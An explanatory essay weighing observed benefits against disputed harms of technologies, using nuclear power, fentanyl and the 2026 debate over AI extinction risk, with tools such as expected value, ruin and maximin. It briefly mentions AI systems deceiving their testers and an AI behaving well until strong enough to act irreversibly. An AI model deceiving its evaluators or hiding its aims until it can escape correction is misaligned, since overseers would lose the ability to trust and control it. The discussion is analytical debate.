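# Should a technology be judged only by its benefits when its dangers are disputed?

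## What the dispute is about

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons both draw their energy from the atomic nucleus, but opinions about their dangers have diverged. Many energy researchers think that people feared nuclear power too much. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima turned voters and governments against reactors, although coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. People much less often call the fear of nuclear weapons excessive. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but few people conclude from this that the weapons are safe.

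The two cases raise the question of how to judge a technology when its good effects are plain and its worst effects are in doubt. An *observed benefit* is a good effect that someone has already measured, in use or in trials, such as the electricity a reactor delivers or the extra yield of a modified crop. A *disputed downside* is a possible harm when informed people disagree about how likely it is, or whether it could happen at all. People have also asked this question about industrial chemicals, and in 2026 they argued about it most loudly over artificial intelligence.

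### The argument of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their builders intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

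Coxon's post had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Forlini considered the issue serious but complained that the post was vague and offered no proof. President Donald Trump called the talk of extinction a hoax and predicted that AI would become a bigger economic engine than oil or the internet, according to the Taiwanese news report *和川普立場有分歧？* from SETN. Vice President JD Vance dismissed the idea of an AI that seizes nuclear weapons and unleashes killer robots, but warned that the strongest models already pose a serious cybersecurity risk, as IANS reported in *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

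Two well-known writers then debated the matter in public for two months. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker stood by his judgement that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker questioned those figures in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

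### Three claims that people run together

People who dismiss a feared harm often make three claims at once. The first is that others fear it because they know too little. When this is said of people who oppose a technology, it is called the *deficit model*. The second, which can be called the *survival argument*, is that the technology is safe because it has not destroyed us. The third is that speculative harm should not count against observed benefit in the decision.

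The deficit model fits the AI case poorly because many of the people who are frightened build the systems. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Critics have therefore moved the charge of ignorance to other subjects, where it is hard to refute because everyone is ignorant of something. Pinker called the extinction debate "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI, sociology" and more, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the people who warn of doom know almost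 nothing about how war works. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable about AI's dangers.

Even if a fear has spread for poor reasons, the feared harm may be real. A villager can fear a dam for a silly reason when the dam is cracked. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a belief that gains credence because people keep hearing it, and the term applies to true beliefs as well as false ones. Lichtenberg argues in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than people who resigned earlier and drew less notice.

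The survival argument can also be judged on its own. Engineers may have good technical reasons to distrust a dam, but if it then holds through fifty floods without a leak, that record counts against their fear. The argument has a problem when the harm would leave nobody to keep a record. Orsi (2026) writes in *So, what's the beef with AI?* that people who shrug off doomsday predictions will be "wrong exactly once", though he does not himself take the talk of extinction within ten years seriously.

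The rule against counting speculative harm is a judgment about what should count, so neither a survey of public knowledge nor a long safety record could establish it. Someone who thinks the fearful are ignorant and the record is good can still want a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe to count. It is also possible to think the fearful are well informed but have not met the burden of proof. People who use the rule sometimes miss that it applies to benefits too. Trump's claim about an economic engine is a forecast, so if only observed effects count, much of that predicted benefit has to be excluded along with the predicted harm.

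### What exactly is in dispute

People who dispute a technology's dangers may disagree about how the harm would occur, how likely it is, how large it would be or who would bear it. Settling one of these questions can leave the others open.

Marcus grants that AI will probably become superintelligent eventually, but says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how superintelligence plus a motive would lead to the death of every human being. Pinker objects to extrapolating "intelligence" as if it were a single quantity of power. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his argument doesn't depend on that idea of intelligence. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word,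 later models will be more intelligent still, and there is no compelling argument that progress will stop just below the human level. Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, accepts that AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity but disputes that it would have a motive to, because he believes such an AI would also be intelligent enough to value humanity (*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026).

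Some disputes over how a technology could cause harm have clear answers. For example, a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because its fuel contains too little of the uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Nobody has an equally clear answer about how AI could cause harm.

People who agree on how a technology could cause harm can still differ widely on how likely that harm is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of this risk for AI, the highest being 99.99 percent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Elon Musk has said around 20 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, declines to give a number but ranks the danger well below that of nuclear holocaust.

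Such lists make it easy to overlook the size of the harm. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question, so two people who answered "10 percent" may have had quite different futures in mind. Orsi worries that even a collapse far short of extinction would be awful. *Today’s AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, similarly compares AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. The immediate effects of nuclear war are sudden and total, while nuclear winter works through uncertain cascades in global systems that could end at very different levels of damage.

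The dispute is also about who bears the risks. A reactor sends electricity across a region, while the people who live nearby carry most of the risk of an accident. A similar pattern has already appeared with AI data centres. In polls that Lichtenberg cites, 71 percent or more of Americans opposed a data centre in their own area, a higher share than oppose a nuclear plant. Franzen fears people who use AI to kill and oppress other people more than he fears the AI. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that AI is already doing harm in war and health care, where exaggerated claims have encouraged uses the technology is not ready for. Adding up benefits and harms can hide how they are distributed. If a project gives 1,000 people one unit of benefit each and takes 50 units from each of ten people, the net benefit is 500 units, but the ten are much worse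 off.

### The tools

*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a technology has a 95 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 5 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, its expected value is 95 − 50 = 45 units, a gain. If the chance of harm is 10 percent instead, the expected value is 90 − 100 = −10 units, a loss. The five-point difference that turns the gain into a loss is much smaller than the range over which experts on AI disagree.

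Many dangers recur each year that the technology exists, so it is useful to measure them by their *annual hazard*, the probability that the catastrophe happens in any one year. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe for n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. At a hazard of 1 percent, that chance is about 90 percent over ten years but only 37 percent over a hundred. Hubinger's 10 percent in a decade would correspond to a constant hazard of a little over 1 percent a year, though the hazard is unlikely to be constant for a technology that changes this fast.

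Both calculations assume that someone knows the odds. Suppose one urn holds ten black balls and ninety white, and another holds a hundred balls in an unknown mixture. A person might put the chance of drawing black at 10 percent for either urn, but the figure has a basis only for the first. Economists, following Frank Knight, call the first case *risk* and the second *uncertainty*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, has put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. According to Axios, he also says that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026).

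One way to get from uncertainty to a usable number is to ask how often similar things have happened before. The set of past cases that someone treats as similar is the *reference class*, and the choice of class can do most of the work. Put AI among all the prophecies of doom that people have ever made, and the record might be a thousand predictions and no doomsday. The blog essay *On AI Doom* argues that scientifically serious fears of human extinction began only with nuclear weapons. If that leaves three comparable cases, none in three is very thin evidence. (Nobody could have observed a fulfilled prophecy of extinction in either class.)

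Losses also differ in whether recovery is possible. *Ruin* is a loss that permits no recovery, such as human extinction. If a gamble adds 20 percent to a player's fortune with probability 0.95 and wipes it out with probability 0.05, each round has an expected gain of 14 percent. After fifty rounds, the players' average fortune is about 700 times the starting stake, but about 92 percent of them have nothing. The average is high because the few remaining players have won enormous sums. If the bad outcome took only half the fortune, a typical player would suffer it two or three times in fifty rounds, recover, and finish far ahead.

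The last tool is a rule for changing one's mind. The odds between two hypotheses before the evidence came in are multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the first were true, divided by how likely it would be if the second were true. Some commentators suspect that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products. Alexander answers that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If, for illustration, such early warnings had an 80 percent chance of occurring with sincere leaders and a 10 percent chance with leaders who were only marketing, the ratio is eight. Someone who began at even odds should now hold eight to one for sincerity, or about 89 percent. This result is little evidence of whether the leaders' belief is correct, which is a separate question. Where the evidence is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is one and belief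 should not change. Lichtenberg's point about Coxon's audience is an example, because if true and false warnings spread equally well, 150 million views are no reason to change one's mind about whether a warning is true.

### Three views

People who use all these tools correctly can still disagree about what to do. On the *benefit-first view*, a technology should go ahead on its benefits until someone shows that it does harm. On the *precautionary view*, a credible possibility of catastrophe justifies restraint before anyone has proved the danger. The *weighing view* is that we should multiply each benefit and possible harm by its probability and compare the results.

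## The case for judging a technology by its benefits until harm is shown

The benefit-first view has two versions. In the strict version, disputed harms don't count, so someone deciding about a new reactor or AI model should consider only its benefits. In the burden-of-proof version, a possible harm counts once the people who fear it produce good evidence for it, and until then the technology goes ahead.

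Critics tend to attack a strict version of this view that the writers they have in mind don't state. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, the philosopher Max More, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson all accept that some harms justify restrictions. They disagree about how much evidence a restriction requires, and particularly about whether someone has to be hurt first. The entrepreneur Stephen Messer argues that the danger from AI isn't real, which is different from arguing that people should ignore an unproven danger.

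### Safety by trial and error

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) makes the oldest and most general of these arguments. It sets out to explain why taking risks makes life safer. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about Wildavsky, quotes the book's opening contrast between trial and error and "trial without error". In trial and error, people try something on a small scale, find out what goes wrong and change it. In trial without error, a central authority tries to predict the dangers and prevent any damage.

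Wildavsky thinks the second approach usually fails because nobody can foresee most of the ways a new thing will go wrong. If a regulator demands a guarantee in advance, the new thing often never gets tried. Nobody learns from it, and any older danger it might have removed remains. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, describes the alternative as very large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown. Some of these end badly, but people discover the hazards before society has committed itself to a response.

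Suppose, for illustration, that inventors propose 100 new technologies. Ninety are good and provide 10 units of benefit each, while ten are bad and do 20 units of damage each before people notice and withdraw them. Allowing everything yields 900 − 200 = 700 units. A regulator who demands proof of safety first keeps out all ten bad technologies, but also sixty good ones whose makers can't supply the proof, which leaves 300 units. Allowing everything is better on these figures as long as the average bad technology does less than 60 units of damage.

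Bans can also backfire. If a regulator bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about, according to a summary of Wildavsky's work by the political thought website Contemporary Thinkers.

His other main argument is that wealth protects people against dangers that nobody predicted, because rich societies have hospitals, sound buildings and spare food. An earthquake of magnitude 6.9 killed 63 people in northern California in 1989, and one of magnitude 7.0 killed more than 100,000 in Haiti in 2010. The Haitian earthquake struck closer to a big city, but flimsy buildings account for much of the difference. Wildavsky calls the ability to recover from a blow and learn from it *resilience*. If growth makes people safer, a safety rule that slows growth also causes deaths, though nobody can identify the victims.

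Wildavsky (1979) held to this view after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident began, he argued that people had become reluctant to face risks in almost every part of life. He thought real dangers were unlikely to have grown so fast in so many areas at once, so he looked for the explanation in the people who were afraid. He may have been right about the general mood, but it is little evidence about reactors, because generally nervous people can still be right about a particular danger.

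### Who has to prove what

More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) turns a similar outlook into a rule for decisions. It opposes the precautionary principle, whose supporters, More complains, imagine a new technology at its worst while assuming that doing without it will have no disastrous consequences. His rule puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Officials should consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", they should keep it in proportion to the likely effects, and they must count the opportunities it would destroy. Econlib (2007) connects this with the economic idea of opportunity cost, in which the progress that a ban prevents is as much a loss as the losses people can see.

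More's test of probability lets officials act before anyone is hurt. But he tells them to deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and the benefits that a ban would prevent are also hypothetical. He could reply that past inventions give us more reason to expect benefits in general than to fear any particular harm.

A second difficulty, which is harder to answer, is that More's rules for ranking threats conflict when the disputed danger is extinction. He gives priority to threats that are more certain and to threats that are irreversible. Extinction is irreversible but its probability is disputed, so the first rule lowers its priority and the second raises it. He also advises choosing the measure with the highest expected value, but officials can't calculate that without the probability people are arguing about.

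Thierer calls his position *permissionless innovation*. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, published by the Mercatus Center, he argues that people should by default be free to experiment with new technologies and business models, unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will do serious harm to society. He told an interviewer, Meyer, that restrictions should generally be a last resort, and gave new drugs as an example of where they may be needed. In *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything*, a 2017 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he wrote that most people who use the phrase mean something like "don't rush to regulate" and rarely want to abolish any law or agency.

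How much this view permits depends on what counts as a compelling case against a technology. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* (2025) describes Thierer's position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", which is a narrower exception than the one in his book. Asbestos causes cancer decades after people breathe it in, so a rule that restricted only near-term threats would have allowed it even if the evidence had been excellent from the start.

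### Andreessen and Messer on AI

In June 2023, Andreessen made the case for AI in an essay published by his venture capital firm, a16z. He argues that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a *moral panic*, a contagious belief that it would destroy the world or society. He grants that many technologies have had bad results, so a panic doesn't prove that there is nothing to worry about. But he objects that panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly.

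One of his two arguments against the fear of extinction is that AI is mathematics and code. It never went through evolution's struggle for survival, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. This argument doesn't settle much, because safety depends on what a system does, whether or not it wants anything. Chess programs, for example, aren't alive either, but the best of them can beat any human.

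Andreessen also argues that the fear of AI is unscientific. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asks, and what would falsify it? This is a fair demand, since people who reply only that nobody can prove AI safe haven't given a reason to think it dangerous. But a forecast of extinction usually rests on smaller predictions that researchers can check, such as that AI systems will sometimes deceive the people who test them. Andreessen's own forecast, that AI may bring the most dramatic economic boom of all time, is no easier to test in advance than a forecast of extinction.

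He does count some future harms. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he wants to counter this with existing laws, AI defences and a ban on any bad use that turns out to be legal. He thinks the greatest risk is that China wins global dominance in AI. This risk is also disputed, and he treats it as a reason to develop AI faster.

Andreessen is more persuasive about who writes the rules. Economists describe Prohibition in America as the work of Baptists, who sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers, who profited from the ban. Andreessen expects companies to use other people's sincere fears about AI in the same way, to get regulation that protects them from competition. If he is right, regulating a disputed harm can weaken competition even when the harm is real.

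Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, argues that people who warn about AI have already been wrong once. He writes that they warned about jobs from about 2013 to 2023, yet unemployment in the United States stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 percent through 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026. He also cites a March 2026 paper by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. He says the same people switched to warning of extinction in late 2023, and he thinks most of them need AI to be dangerous because the danger makes them important.

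The employment figures count against anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now, but they are weak evidence about extinction, which would have to happen in a different way. Andreessen was already attacking the fear of extinction in June 2023 and called it the original fear about AI, so Messer is wrong that it was invented later that year to replace a failed story about jobs. Messer also co-founded a technology company, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI. If a stake in the outcome discredits the people who give warnings, it discredits these two as well.

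### The lesson of nuclear power

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), written while he was working at OpenAI, Aaronson discusses the activists who fought nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s. They felt sure they were preventing meltdowns, poisoned water and the spread of nuclear weapons, and Aaronson says he has never read of one who had any doubt. He argues that they were in fact destroying the human future, because by tying nuclear power up in bureaucracy and driving up its cost, they forced the world to rely more on fossil fuels and so created the conditions for today's climate crisis.

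The example shows that a restriction can do more harm than the thing it restricts, even when its supporters have no doubts. Researchers have since tried to measure the harm done by the retreat from nuclear power. The example gives less support to a rule against counting disputed harms, because people already knew that coal smoke killed. Anyone who had compared a reactor with the coal plant that would replace it could have avoided the mistake while still taking meltdowns seriously. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that many activists also expected fossil fuels to run out soon. To explain why he distrusts every detailed long-range scenario, including utopian ones, Aaronson adds that the activists would have saved civilisation after all if global warming turned out to be the only thing holding off another ice age. Alexander agrees with him about nuclear power but replies, in Astral Codex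 Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, that nobody should bet everything at once, even on a good bet.

Aaronson comes closest to the strict version when he suggests that wonder and curiosity should outweigh fear until some concrete harm from AI reaches 0.001 percent of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so by that measure the threshold is about 12 deaths a year. When he wrote, he knew of no deaths caused by ChatGPT, but families have since sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame on it.

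He also gives weight to a catastrophe that nobody has observed. His "Faust parameter" is the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, and he says it might be as high as 2 percent. Many of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more. Someone who shared Aaronson's values but trusted those researchers' estimates could still oppose the technology.

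### Measured benefits and imagined harms

These writers argue that once a benefit has arrived, people can measure it, which limits what its supporters can claim. An imagined harm has no such limit, because someone can always think of a worse one. Suppose a drug will save 1,000 lives, but a critic suggests a one-in-a-million chance that it will somehow kill all 8 billion people on earth. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths, so the drug fails, and no trial could rule out a chance so small. If harms like this count, no technology can pass. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses Thierer's version of this complaint, that "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios" always ends up guiding policy.

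This is a good reason to ask for evidence before counting a harm. But people have imagined AI's benefits as freely as its harms. Andreessen writes of technologies to reach the stars and of a material utopia. Messer promises the most magical period any generation has lived through, provided "we do not screw it up".

The benefits measured so far are smaller, but some are impressive. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as 박 (2026) reported in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. General doctors scored 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches and 22 percent without them. On cases from American emergency departments,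 the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

Simulated cases have a known answer, so researchers can count correct diagnoses and compare doctors with machines without putting anyone in danger. They cannot show whether patients recover faster or live longer, a limit on patient outcomes that EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The comparison also left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such hard cases in hospitals, as Сизов (2026) noted in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. Medical journals tend to pick unusual cases, and a high score on those is weak evidence of how a system would treat the many patients who have little wrong with them. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Until the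 results are in, Microsoft has measured only diagnostic skill and can only predict whether the system will save lives.

A benefit like this is also hard to weigh against the fear of extinction because the two concern different models. According to Сизов, the system did best when it ran on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which already exist, while most warnings of extinction concern much more powerful successors. Good diagnoses from GPT-5.5 are a reason to keep using it, but counting them in favour of building its successors requires extrapolation, as does fearing those successors. The study gives some support to extrapolating the benefits, since much of the improvement came from using stronger models.

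### The fentanyl test

In his newsletter, Slow Boring, the political writer Matthew Yglesias describes what he calls the Techno-Optimist's Fallacy. It takes the accurate observation that technological progress has on the whole been enormously good for people and concludes that every piece of progress is good. His counterexample is fentanyl, whose makers and dealers became much more productive over about ten years, with disastrous results. In the United States, deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to more than 70,000 in 2022.

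Yglesias was answering Andreessen's later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). In it, Andreessen claims that a campaign against technology has demoralised society for six decades under names including "existential risk" and "Precautionary Principle", as Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported.

Nobody disputes fentanyl's harm now, so testing the strict version with this example requires an earlier date. Suppose that in 2012 someone had proposed selling fentanyl in ordinary shops. Its benefit was clear, since hospitals had used it as a powerful painkiller for decades, while mass deaths among shoppers were only a forecast. If anyone had disputed that forecast, the strict version would have required officials to allow the sales until harm was shown.

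Defenders of the burden-of-proof version have a good reply. Pharmacologists knew how small a dose of fentanyl can stop a person's breathing, and long experience with heroin had shown how people use such drugs. That is surely a compelling case in Thierer's sense. But the burden-of-proof version passes this test only if indirect evidence, from pharmacology and from similar drugs, counts before anyone has tallied the deaths from fentanyl itself. Anyone who accepts such evidence about fentanyl can't reject a warning about AI merely because AI hasn't yet done the harm. They can still say that the evidence about AI is much weaker and that nobody has had long experience with a comparable machine.

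One of Yglesias's readers replied that techno-optimists really mean that activists and officials are bad judges of which progress to allow. The history of nuclear power lends this some support, and Yglesias blames 1970s activism for making reactors uneconomic. But he points out that flushing nuclear waste down the toilet would still be really bad, so the best amount of regulation isn't zero. Distrust of officials is a reason to give them fewer decisions and clearer rules, but it doesn't resolve how to handle a danger that private companies can't or don't want to prevent.

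### When the first error is final

People can learn from an error only if they survive it. In the example of the 100 technologies, suppose that one of the ten bad ones does 1,000 units of damage instead of 20. Allowing everything then yields 900 − 180 − 1,000 = −280 units, much worse than the cautious regulator's 300. If the damage is human extinction, no later gains can make up the loss.

In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance, although he thinks resilience is usually the better strategy. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They were partly describing how the world looks to a society that has lost confidence,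 so the passage doesn't imply that they thought such situations were common. But if the warnings about AI are correct, AI presents such a situation.

To decide whether Wildavsky's argument covers AI, someone therefore has to predict whether AI could fail beyond recovery, and his main objection to anticipation is that people are bad at such predictions. Small trials help if small failures come before the large one and resemble it. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths and led to better training for reactor operators, much as Wildavsky would have expected.

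Aaronson is counting on such warnings. He compares AI to an alien that has landed on earth and grows more powerful by the day but hasn't drawn a weapon, and he concludes that until we learn more "we should hold our fire". Waiting is sensible if a dangerous AI would first do damage that people could survive and recognise, but much riskier if an AI could behave well until it was strong enough to do something irreversible, because the harm that proved the danger might leave nobody to act on it.

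## The case for giving possible catastrophe priority

People who hold the precautionary view think a danger that might leave no survivors is reason enough to act in advance. They disagree about which dangers qualify and how much to give up to avoid them, so an objection that refutes one version of the view often does not apply to another.

### Rio and Wingspread

The legal form of the idea is the *precautionary principle*. West German environmental policy used a forerunner of it in the 1970s. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a government may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

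Governments gave up very little by agreeing not to use a lack of certainty as an excuse for delay. They could still object that a measure cost too much or that the damage would be minor. Max More puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, but he doesn't demand certainty, so even he could probably accept the agreement.

A stronger version came from 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists whom the environmental network SEHN convened at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. Their statement, included in SEHN's announcement *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established the causes. It puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, and in SEHN's summary those responsible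 for the activity "must vouch for its harmlessness".

The Wingspread wording demands much more. If a company wants to sell a new detergent and one small study suggests that it gives some people a mild rash, the Rio wording doesn't apply, because a mild rash is neither serious nor irreversible. Under the Wingspread wording, the company has to show that the detergent is harmless, which it can never fully do. Even if it tests 3,000 people and none of them gets a rash, it can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. The Wingspread participants did ask officials to examine the alternatives to an activity, including doing nothing. But *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, a 2004 article, points out that they did not specify who should pay for precaution, how much of it is too much, or what to do when protecting the environment would harm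 human health.

### Jonas on hope and fear

Neither wording explains why a forecast of harm should count for more than an equally uncertain forecast of benefit. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had tried to do so in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argues that when nobody can be sure what a powerful technology will do, people should listen more to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss.

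One of his reasons is that a large undertaking has many more ways to fail than to succeed. Mistakes in evolution are tolerable because each change is small, but modern technology makes large changes. He also thinks people should look for a technology's dangers at the start, when they are still free to decide against it, because they may not be free to stop once jobs and habits depend on it.

Jonas's main reason for giving possible catastrophe priority is that nobody is ever entitled to gamble with the existence of humanity. He accepts that people may gamble with their own fortunes and can't always avoid gambling with other people's. He also thinks a statesman may risk a whole nation's future to save it from destruction, but not to improve a life that is already tolerable, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

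The argument about missed targets is weak by itself. Most possible arrangements of an airliner's parts would never fly, but airliners rarely crash, because engineers aim for the few arrangements that work. The argument about stakes is much stronger, but it covers only dangers to humanity as a whole, so it leaves out most of what people fear from chemicals or reactors. It also has an exception that supporters of AI can use. Jonas allows the statesman to gamble to avoid destruction, and anyone who expects AI to save humanity from some other disaster is proposing a similar gamble.

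Jonas also defends people who predict disasters that never arrive. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he writes in a passage that appears in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, so he thinks it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. This is fair when people heeded the warning and changed course, but the alarmists can't claim credit if nobody did anything and the disaster still failed to arrive.

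### Choosing the least bad worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses an illustration of the rule from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A a person receives either $100 or a bullet, and under option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who follows maximin takes B. But if the chance of the bullet were known to be one in ten million, many people would take A, since an eight-mile drive in America carries roughly that chance of a death.

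Maximin would be absurd as a rule for every decision. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year and at worst would lose $10 million. Officials who followed maximin would have to ban it. The political philosopher John Rawls recommended the rule only under three conditions, and Gardiner (2004) restricts the precautionary principle to the same three. The people choosing must lack reliable information about the probabilities and care little about the gains they would forgo, and the options they reject must have possible outcomes they could not accept. In a 2006 paper, Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

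Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions for using maximin. Some of the predicted outcomes were catastrophic and their probabilities were unknown, while the usual estimate of the cost of stabilising emissions was about 2 percent of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that if Americans permanently lost 2 percent of their income, income per person would double by 2062 instead of 2060. Sunstein objects that following maximin here would mean much higher energy prices and probably more poverty and unemployment, so nobody should treat the costs as trivial. Gardiner claims only that they are small compared with the possible catastrophe. But even that comparison depends on how likely the catastrophe is, because 2 percent of world production is a lot to pay to remove a one-in-a-billion danger.

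AI easily meets Gardiner's conditions about unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. Hinton calls the probability estimates wild guesses, and extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. The condition about gains is much harder to meet, since many people hope AI will cure diseases, and Sunstein expects that eliminating its worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health and safety. Gardiner's rule fits better if the choice is between building powerful AI soon and building it some years later, because waiting would lose only the gains of those years.

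Officials also usually know something about the probabilities. Sunstein thinks they can usually put bounds on a risk, such as above 1 percent and below 5 percent. He points out that Gardiner has to make a similar judgment, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging that its probability is trivial.

A society that followed maximin for every uncertain catastrophe could spend all its money on them and have none left for more likely disasters. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 uncertain catastrophes and an equal number of lesser disasters, some of which are 90 percent likely.

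### Small chances of ruin

Gardiner's case weakens as people learn more about the odds. But as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains, people can give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when they know the probabilities. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) offers a reason for doing so.

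Suppose a society takes repeated gambles, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin. Its chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. That chance falls to 37 percent after 10,000 gambles and below 1 percent after 50,000. Yet each gamble looks reasonable by itself, and anyone who accepted the first has no reason to refuse the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

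The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if the gambles go on indefinitely and don't become safer. At one gamble a year, a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin adds up to a 50 percent chance after about 6,900 years. If the first gamble carries a 1 percent risk and the risk halves each time, the chance of surviving an endless series is about 98 percent. So the argument is most worrying for a society that keeps inventing equally dangerous things and gets no better at handling them.

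Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts for ever. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. The argument is too strong, because it makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as bad as a one-in-ten chance. It also gives no way to choose between options if they all carry some chance of extinction. Taleb and colleagues avoid some of these results by treating certain risks as practically zero, such as natural variations that the earth has survived trillions of times. But that requires judging probabilities, which the infinite loss seemed to make unnecessary.

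Taleb and colleagues reserve the precautionary principle for harm that can spread through a whole system and in which a single event can outweigh all the others put together. The principle wouldn't stop people from crossing the road, they argue, because one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to anyone else. Statisticians call a quantity *fat-tailed* when a single case can outweigh many others combined. Wealth is an example, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion, whereas no one person's weight makes much difference to the total for a city.

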